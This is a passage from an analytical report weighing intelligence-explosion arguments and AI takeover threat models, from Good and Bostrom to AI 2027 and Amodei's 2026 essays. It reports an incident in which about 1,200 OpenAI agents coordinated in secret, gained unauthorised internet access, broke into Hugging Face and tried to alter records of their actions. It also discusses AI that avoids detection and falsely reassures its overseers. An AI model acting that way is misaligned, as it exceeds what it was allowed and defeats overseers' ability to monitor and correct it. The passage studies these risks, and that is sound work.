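METR's central estimate for Anthropic corresponds to the second row, where the gap is still modest. The gaps in the table assume that the pace is constant, ideas don't spread from the leader to the rival, and nobody leaks or copies a model.

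A constant pace matters because the full 30-month gap takes time to open. If progress is ten times faster for only one month, the gap peaks at 12 months and falls back to three once the rival has had the same month of faster progress. If the pace builds up gradually, as in the 17-month timetable of Chan and colleagues, the gap is only about 18 months when progress first becomes ten times faster, because the leader was progressing more slowly for most of the previous three months. The gap would reach 30 months about five weeks later.

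The spread of ideas can matter even more. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress took years to speed up. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that the argument was wrong because it conflated a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a wind that pushes both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the distance between the cars barely grows and the lead in seconds shrinks. If a tenfold speed-up came entirely from such discoveries, a three-month lead would shrink to nine days, because the rival would have the same amount of progress to make up but would make it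 ten times faster.

At a tenfold pace, the gap could therefore be three months or 30, depending on how much of the speed-up the leader keeps to itself. It could be much larger if the rival failed to automate its research and learned nothing from the leader, because the rival would then fall behind by another nine months' worth of progress every month.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research but also learns from the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, catching up would take 12 months instead of six, because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, a rival whose own research stayed at the old pace would fall about seven years' worth of progress behind a leader running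 ten times faster, but learning at this rate would then keep the gap from growing. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and nobody has measured how fast ideas would spread during an intelligence explosion.

Leads in AI have been short so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly 12 times as much private AI investment in 2024, yet gained no durable lead in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. A developer that used its best models only for its own research would also give rivals less to learn from.

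*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the strongest version of the argument from leads, which is that once AI does all AI research, the gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. This holds only if progress keeps accelerating and the leader's ideas stay private. If r is below 1, progress slows after the initial jump, and a three-month lead amounts to less and less progress.

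The arithmetic also applies to regulators, courts and voters. If a developer keeps each new model private for three months while AI progresses ten times faster than before, they know only about AI that is 30 months out of date, measured at the old pace of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to such systems could threaten existing institutions, for instance by using AI to persuade key decision-makers.

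### When oversight can't keep up

Rapid progress can cause oversight to fail even if a developer has no rivals. At ten times the old pace, a developer would make 14 months' worth of progress during a six-week evaluation, so the results would describe an outdated model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the concern that automation could speed up AI without speeding up the human and institutional processes that respond to it. Decision-makers in a hurry might also adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

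The danger therefore depends on how fast AI progresses relative to oversight. If AI tools let evaluators finish their work in four days instead of six weeks, the evaluators would not fall behind if AI progress became ten times faster.

Whether evaluation falls behind the feedback loop also depends on whether developers wait for the results. If a company couldn't use a new model for research until the evaluation was over, the evaluation would slow the loop. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover this use inadequately or don't specify what companies must report. A company that fears losing its lead also has a strong reason not to wait.

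Automating research can weaken oversight even if progress continues at today's pace, because people who no longer do the research lose the chance and the expertise to spot problems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI reported the incident in July 2026, and independent investigators published their findings in August. If progress were ten times faster, a one-month investigation would take as long as ten months of progress at today's pace, and no one could act on the findings until it ended.

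### When one step skips the warnings

Faster progress could also mean larger jumps from one model to the next. Ord warns that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. The size of a jump is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between models. If progress becomes ten times faster and a company still builds a new model every three months, each model improves on the last by what used to take 30 months. If the company builds one every nine days instead, the jumps stay the same size, but people have only nine days to learn from each model.

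A slow training run limits how explosive growth can be, because progress cannot reach a mathematical singularity if each round of the loop has a minimum length. But any increase in pace then makes the jump in each round larger, so it is easier to skip a dangerous stage without noticing.

Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, AI would spend 12 months in a stage where it is capable enough to try to deceive people but not to succeed. With a new model every three months, at least one will fall in this stage if progress is no more than four times faster. At ten times the old pace, the chance of this is 40%. Developers could raise this chance by testing models partway through training.

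The stage of visible early failures may also be short for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI progress. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls such failures "warning shots" and notes that an AI may learn how to avoid being caught soon after it learns why power is useful. If so, people might see few warning shots even if capabilities rise gradually. Nobody knows how long the stage would last, or therefore how much acceleration it would take to skip it.

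### Years of progress are not a unit of power

A gap of 30 months does not show who would win a conflict, because AI capability has no agreed scale. Thirty months of progress might turn a mediocre hacker into one that can break into almost any network, or might raise a system's accuracy on some tasks from 99% to 99.9%.

Any argument that acceleration leads to takeover therefore also needs the premise that the extra capability is enough to take power and keep it against everyone who would resist. When the argument concerns a lead over rivals, writers call an advantage large enough to make world domination possible a "decisive strategic advantage". The premise is contested. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, describes the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Evidence about returns to AI research cannot settle that dispute.

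### Arguments that need no explosion

Carlsmith lists five kinds of dramatic take-off, including an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement, but assumes none of them. The argument concerns AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The premises are that people will have strong reasons to deploy such systems, that it will be much easier to build ones that look safe than ones that never seek power in unintended ways, and that some deployed systems will seek power and together permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

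Some takeover arguments rely on competition and deception where others rely on rapid AI progress. Cautious developers fall behind careless ones, and a system with the goal of being deployed has a reason to behave well during tests. Even clear warning shots may lead only to superficial fixes, since penalising an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects.

Acceleration would mainly affect the step from seeking power to getting it. Carlsmith thinks people could well correct failures in time, especially if capabilities rise gradually. Rapid progress would give them less experience to learn from, cause more general upheaval and turn a small lead into a larger advantage. The argument can succeed without an intelligence explosion, but one would strengthen it.

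Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios in which AI spreads through the whole economy. In one, AI gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or increasing profit, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until a shock such as a war or cyberattack makes recovery impossible. Many of them then fail or defect together.

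Christiano says that fast progress makes both problems worse, but he is worried even if the transition takes several years. With a fast enough take-off, the same basic problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Acceleration would change where the failure happens and who could notice it.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor AI systems that plot to seize power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil-rich states today. If AI also staffs the police and the army, officers and soldiers can no longer restrain the government by refusing orders. Companies and states that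 keep people in charge lose to those that don't, so human influence can disappear even if every AI does what its users ask.

This is a takeover argument only in a broad sense, because it doesn't require anyone to seize control. Speed supports the argument but is secondary. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt, and they worry that faster cultural change would give people less time to build resistance to harmful ideas. But the process could also take decades.

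All of these arguments depend on some AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled well below human ability in most kinds of work, companies and governments would still need people, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues would lose most of its force. But these arguments require AI only to reach a certain level, not to reach it quickly, and ordinary human research could be enough to get it there.

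### Can safety and defence speed up too?

Acceleration could also help the people trying to reduce the risks. Chan and colleagues suggest that defence might keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, where both happen mostly on computers, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

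Suppose a new biological threat appears every ten months, and producing and distributing a vaccine takes ten months. If threats are designed ten times faster but vaccine manufacturing does not speed up, a new threat appears every month and people are waiting for ten vaccines at once instead of one.

In Gan's model, much depends on how fast AI safety research moves relative to AI progress. Half of the danger builds up over the months in which powerful AI is in use, and the other half comes from the steps to more capable models with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both. In the main example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the chance of a catastrophe during that time is 75%.

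If the same progress took 1.8 months and safety research continued at its old pace, the model would imply a chance of about 93%, because developers would have learned only a tenth as much. If safety research also ran ten times faster, the chance would fall to about 53%, because people would spend less time exposed to each level of danger. The two effects balance when safety research runs between five and six times faster. The 75% is an assumption of the scenario, and the balance would shift if less of the danger came from the passage of time. But the calculation shows that acceleration could reduce the total risk if safety research nearly kept up.

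Whether safety research would keep up depends partly on how well AI can do it. Claude agents did well in the experiment on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but that task had a fixed goal and an automatic score, which much safety research lacks. It also depends on whether people can trust the AI doing the work, since a misaligned system could give its overseers false reassurance faster than they could check it.

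Developers can influence which research speeds up first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends that crucial protective applications be among the first to receive large amounts of automated research. People could prepare now, for instance by assembling the data needed to automate alignment research. One organisation can often do this alone, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may require everyone to agree.

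## Which takeover arguments assert the loop without a model?

Takeover arguments that depend on accelerating AI progress differ in how their authors support that premise. Some authors simply assert that automated research will accelerate progress, with no reason that bears on the rate. Others give reasons but no quantities. A few estimate the effect by putting numbers on returns, bottlenecks and delays, using a method that could have shown no acceleration. A formula doesn't count as an estimate if its inputs were chosen to guarantee an explosion.

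An author may also support a weaker claim than the conclusion needs. Evidence that AI makes research three times faster supports a speed-up, but a scenario in which one project overpowers the world within weeks depends on an intelligence explosion. Good's 1965 passage has this gap, because it gives a reason why the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one but covers every later round only with the word "unquestionably".

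### Chalmers makes the step explicit

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into a numbered argument. He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument allows for "defeaters" that could prevent these steps, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

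The step to AI just above human level relies on an "extendible method", a way of building AI that people can easily improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy is no smarter. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

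The step to superintelligence in Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis, under which a designer that is 10% more intelligent can design systems that are 10% more intelligent. He calls this the most crucial assumption. If it holds, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations at 10% each. That is 49 years if a generation lasts a year and 49 weeks if it lasts a week, so the thesis doesn't determine how long the rise takes. Chalmers bases his claim about speed on a separate premise, that advanced AI will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

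The thesis doesn't imply acceleration either. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential and its rate never rises. Chalmers also describes a version in which each system is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last. The first generation takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. All the acceleration comes from the doubling of speed.

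Chalmers offers only brief evidence for proportionality. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this comparison comes from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it is poor evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example may not include even one full round of the loop.

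In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which responds to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and regretted that no commentator had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close by pointing out that gains which shrink each time approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each gain. That answers the logical point, but the dispute is about whether real gains would be that large.

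Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher in the audience raised at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but almost nobody would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because brains have limited capacity and a 10% better teacher need not produce 10% better teachers. AI design may well be different, but showing that requires evidence about returns, which Good's argument does not provide.

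A takeover would also require abilities other than the one that improves itself. Chalmers expects an explosion in one ability, such as programming, to improve some of the others, but he calls the extent of this an open question.

### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to a model. As Thorstad sets it out, Bostrom treats the growth of an AI system's intelligence, I, as a ratio:

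dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires.

If the AI does its own design work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt is then proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I² and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

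Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires recalcitrance to keep falling. Low but constant recalcitrance would make exponential growth fast, perhaps fast enough to fit years of progress into months, but the growth rate would not rise. Most of Bostrom's reasons concern how low recalcitrance might be. He suggests that quick simplifications may follow once someone has emulated a brain in software, and that an AI could absorb an enormous library or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these three suggestions plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough, and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns for emulations. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be all that is missing, and that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad regards these two suggestions as restatements of the hypothesis.

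Bostrom uses history to argue that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law plus advances in software. This "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, and concludes that hardware gains had become more recalcitrant.

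That conclusion does not follow from Bostrom's definition. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so a two-year doubling at the end added about two million times as many transistors as one at the start. Research effort per added transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold. If I is the number of transistors, correcting Bostrom's figure for effort changes dI/dt from I² to about I^1.8, and the model still explodes.

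Thorstad's other correction, that doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence, matters much more. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of intelligence, that amount took 18 times as much effort by the end of the period as at the start, and the model doesn't even produce exponential growth. The historical argument therefore depends almost entirely on how intelligence relates to hardware.

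Bostrom's assumption sets the idea-difficulty parameter β in Jones's law to zero, which means a team of fixed size could sustain exponential progress forever. Later estimates from Chan and colleagues, restated with λ = 1, give a β of about 0.72. Each doubling of software would then lower recalcitrance by about 18%, compared with 50% in Bostrom's model, so progress would still accelerate, but much more gradually.

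Bostrom's takeover argument uses the strongest version of the premise. He thinks superintelligence will probably emerge either within minutes to days or within months to years, and that at that speed one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its AI could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom acknowledges that a slower process would give rivals more time to compete and humanity more time to react.

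### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the missing return curves

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tries to state the question in terms an economist could use. He identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI gains by using its abilities to get better algorithms or more computing power. He notes that very little work had dealt formally with Good's thesis.

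Yudkowsky argues partly from the history of chess programs and from human evolution. He suggests that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour a larger one only if the benefits outweigh the extra energy use. On this reading, better algorithms made additional hardware more valuable, which would make a loop that improves both more plausible.

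Yudkowsky himself warns against using brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence scales. Human evolution also differs from automated research because our ancestors did not redesign their own brains. Natural selection shaped those brains, and it did not become more effective as they improved. The evidence therefore covers the returns to better brains but not the feedback from better brains to better design.

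This argument is informal by the test above, but Yudkowsky also proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves, so that historical observations could prove some of them wrong. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the subject as an open problem in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), and Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take it up. Later estimates of r provide much of what he asked for, although most measure efficiency, not intelligence.

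Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter. As Chalmers reports it, Hanson argued that intelligence is already growing without any AI loop, since IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture and the economy make whole societies more capable. Hanson's point was that these trends, if they continued, would eventually lead to superintelligence too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human, and that Hanson gave no argument that cultural growth is fast enough to make up the difference.

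Much in this exchange depends on how quickly AI advances. If only the final level matters, an AI loop is one of several routes to it, and Hanson is right that it deserves no special alarm. But takeover arguments usually depend on AI reaching that level before everyone else can adapt. Hanson also compares conflict between humans and machines to ordinary conflict between generations, which legal contracts can help manage. Chalmers doubts that people would have enough to offer a vastly more powerful AI, or that it would have much reason to respect human law. Hanson's comparison is more persuasive if power shifts over decades, as it does between generations, than if it shifts within a year.

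### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt a strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Later research has quantified four of these reasons, though some of the estimates are little better than guesses.

| Objection | What would measure it | Estimates so far |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence | No single quantity | None |
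| Good ideas get harder to find | Returns to research effort, r | Most central values between 0.8 and 1.9, probably too high for a fixed stock of chips |
| One bottleneck is enough to slow growth | Elasticity of substitution, σ, and the share of tasks AI can do | Between −0.10 and 2.58 for σ from a single dataset |
| Physical constraints end fast growth | How much better software can get on existing chips | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, mostly guesswork |
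| Intelligence rises more slowly than its inputs | Gain in research productivity for each step in AI capability | About 9% per index point, where acceleration needs about 15% |

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who looks for them. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles.

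But the number of AI researchers also compounds. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72 again, and enough chips for every experiment, ten doublings of software would slow a fixed team 147-fold but multiply the AI workforce 1,024-fold, so progress would be about seven times faster. Thorstad notes that many defenders of the hypothesis already include diminishing productivity in their models. The objection therefore counts against the hypothesis only if productivity declines steeply enough to outweigh the growth in AI researchers.

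His bottleneck objection applies the weak-link argument to algorithms. If a tenth of the steps cannot get faster, unlimited growth is impossible, but a tenfold speed-up is still possible, and some takeover arguments need no more than that.

Thorstad's physical constraints apply mostly to chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits risk overheating, and new factories cost billions of dollars. A loop that improves only software avoids these constraints. Software has its own limits, though, and Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable performance. The estimates of how much they can still improve are more optimistic, but they rely heavily on comparisons with the brain.

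The last objection is the most damaging to Bostrom's argument. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

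### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis. In their model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute by default. A reader of their draft raised a version of Thorstad's last objection: language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, so doubling the computing power will not double the results.

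Kirk-Giannini answered that copying an AI researcher differs from spending more computing power on one answer, because the copies can work on many different problems. He argued that if a company could duplicate a talented engineer named Ava, ten copies might contribute at least as much as ten new hires, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies but thought that a staff made up entirely of Avas would share her blind spots.

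The reply shows that Thorstad's evidence about performance doesn't rule out a loop. AI could do far more research without getting much smarter, if the copies find enough different things to do. But the reply defends only what Ord calls a labour explosion. Bostrom's scenario requires an AI whose abilities far exceed any human's, so linear gains in performance are still a problem for it.

The same reader also found that the draft gave a central r of 1.51 for linear programming, where the cited table has a median of 1.08. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the draft needed correcting. He said he had meant to use the source's simpler estimates, which are higher and which he trusts more.

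Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI could plausibly improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

Moving to a weaker claim is the most effective answer to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. He calls the claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. A low prior is reasonable for growth that continues until AI exceeds us as we exceed mice, but much less reasonable for a few years in which progress runs several times faster, especially now that METR estimates a doubling at one company. However, the weaker claim fits an argument about evaluators who fall behind, and does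 little to support one about an AI that can overpower the whole world.

Thorstad names three things that people must establish if they give up the strong hypothesis but still argue that AI could take over. They must explain how AI could come to dominate when rivals have time to respond. They must show that ordinary advantages such as hacking, money and influence are enough for a permanent takeover, which he thinks Carlsmith has not done in enough detail. And if the danger is further away, they must explain why people should act now, when today's safety research may not apply to later systems. The last point has weakened somewhat since 2024, because companies already report that AI contributes heavily to their own research.

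### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the loop central to a policy argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He states that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He calls this recursive self-improvement and warns that, left unchecked, "it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

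The speed-up in this passage has some support. Amodei points to accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two months later METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that was probably due mostly to AI. Amodei gives no estimate for the step from there to progress that outruns control, though he does word it as a possibility.

Amodei's conclusion that companies should improve their models more slowly has a second basis. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of AI systems can do today. A more capable group with similar goals could cause catastrophic damage, and AI could become that capable whether progress is fast or slow. But his timetable for this danger depends on the loop. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, "given the accelerating rate" of AI development.

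Sceptics had already questioned Anthropic's earlier essay, *When AI builds itself*. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that big AI companies were jumping on a recursive self-improvement "hype train". Giansiracusa told the magazine that progress might speed up or might not, and saw no cause for concern. That conclusion is as much an informal judgment as the one it rejects, because uncertainty about whether progress will speed up is not evidence that it won't.

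The table compares the support in each text with the claim that its author goes on to use.

| Text | How the author supports the loop | What the support could establish | What the author uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Asserts it after the first machine | One better machine | An explosion |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Argues informally from Turing's example | Steady gains in each generation | Superintelligence within decades |
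| Bostrom, 2014 | Argues informally, with a formula | Fast progress for a time | An explosion that leaves one project dominant |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Argues informally and asks for a model | That returns might increase | An explosion as an open question |
| Amodei, 2026 | Reports a speed-up and asserts the rest | A speed-up | Possible loss of control |

### From twice as fast to out of control

Amodei's two essays move from describing faster AI progress to the stronger claim that it could accelerate out of control. The September essay calls faster progress recursive self-improvement, which is accurate if the term covers any feedback from AI to AI research. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". It describes one of them, a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research, as "a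 control rod" that stops the automation loop from accelerating out of control.

A control rod keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away, so the image implies that without one the loop would pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A doubled pace doesn't show that, because it is compatible with almost any value of r. Suppose AI takes over all research at a laboratory that is already progressing at twice its original pace. After six more doublings of software, the laboratory would be progressing at ten times its original pace with the λ and β of Chan and colleagues, but at little more than half that original pace if λ were 0.7 and β were 1.0.

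Salvaggio describes similar reasoning among commentators, saying that METR's report and a belief in recursion have led influential observers to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicted in November that AI was "a couple of months away" from matching the best humans at AI research. He expected this to lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

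METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks, not how close AI is to the best human researchers. Salvaggio cites evidence that the remaining gap is large. In a study from the summer, AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and those researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could set up experiments, but they did not respond properly to feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

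Patel's 2030 date is easier to defend, and it might not need an explosion. If progress continued at twice its old pace, the three to four years until then would bring as much progress as six to eight years did before. Whether that is enough depends on how far AI has to go in each field, and on whether gains in coding and mathematics carry over to other fields.

### When is it fair to assume the loop?

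An author can reasonably assume an intelligence explosion to work out what would follow from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, says that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure and monitor them becomes much more important. No estimate of r could refute that statement, because it leaves open how likely the condition is.

But an argument that assumes an explosion has to present its conclusion as conditional on one. Suppose an author thinks an explosion has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a takeover half the time. This route then adds five percentage points to the total risk of takeover. If the author assumes the explosion and reports 50% as the risk of takeover, the danger from this route looks ten times larger than the author thinks it is.

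High stakes can also justify planning for an explosion even if no one has shown that one is likely. Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would be reason enough for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. A small probability is enough to support such a modest request, but Amodei asks for much more, including legislation that would limit how fast companies can develop AI. Defenders of a more burdensome precaution need to say more about how likely the danger is and how much the precaution would reduce it.

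The second part is difficult to do without a model. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes waiting 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once the loop takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

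*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in an existing model of the loop. There, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. So even someone who accepts Amodei's assumption about the loop has reason to doubt that this precaution would gain as much time as he wants.

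## Which takeover arguments rest on a model, and does it carry them?

Some takeover arguments put numbers on the feedback loop. These numbers come from a few models built by a small group of people, several of whom also wrote the arguments. Tom Davidson, for example, built a model of the loop in 2023 and later co-wrote both *AI-Enabled Coups* and the paper by Chan and colleagues.

### Davidson's 2023 model

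Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* divides AI research, on both software and chips, into many tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute, which combines training compute and software efficiency. Total research input rises with this automation and with the number of chips available for experiments and for running AI workers. The model uses a version of Jones's law to calculate how much this input improves software, and better software raises effective compute again.

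The central quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing it takes four years at a steady pace, but only three if automation doubles the pace halfway across.

Davidson estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the human brain, because it can't be measured as growth in chips and algorithms can. His model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

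The main model was not meant to describe what happens after full automation, but a separate part of the report gives a 65% chance that the software loop would then keep accelerating by itself. In the median case, effective compute would rise 100- to 1,000-fold, equal to two to three years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year. That would be enough to strain oversight, but it is much less than a story about an unstoppable superintelligence requires.

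### How *AI 2027* gets from coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding in March 2027, superintelligence follows in December, and misaligned AI takes over in one of the two endings. The scenario's speed comes from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines four milestones.

A superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer at 30 times the speed, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all of AI research. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. A superintelligence has a similar advantage in every cognitive task.

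For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much AI would speed up software progress and how long humans without AI help would need to reach the next milestone on the same chips.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 |
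| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | December 2027 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which the speed-ups compress into about a year. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, and its 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

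Kokotajlo and Lifland get the speed-up of 5 by listing ways unlimited fast coding could help and multiplying their estimated effects. They guess, for instance, that a company could make research 1.5 to 3 times faster by concentrating its chips on its most valuable project. Smaller experiments, fewer bugs and more elaborate tests contribute smaller factors. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5, and they say this is just a guess.

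Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the speedup from the superhuman researcher. The first, a similar list of factors, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The second started from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute, which gave a pace of 22%. Researchers who think 30 times as fast would then progress about seven times as fast. Adjustments for the number, quality and sameness of the AI researchers raised the speedup to 26.

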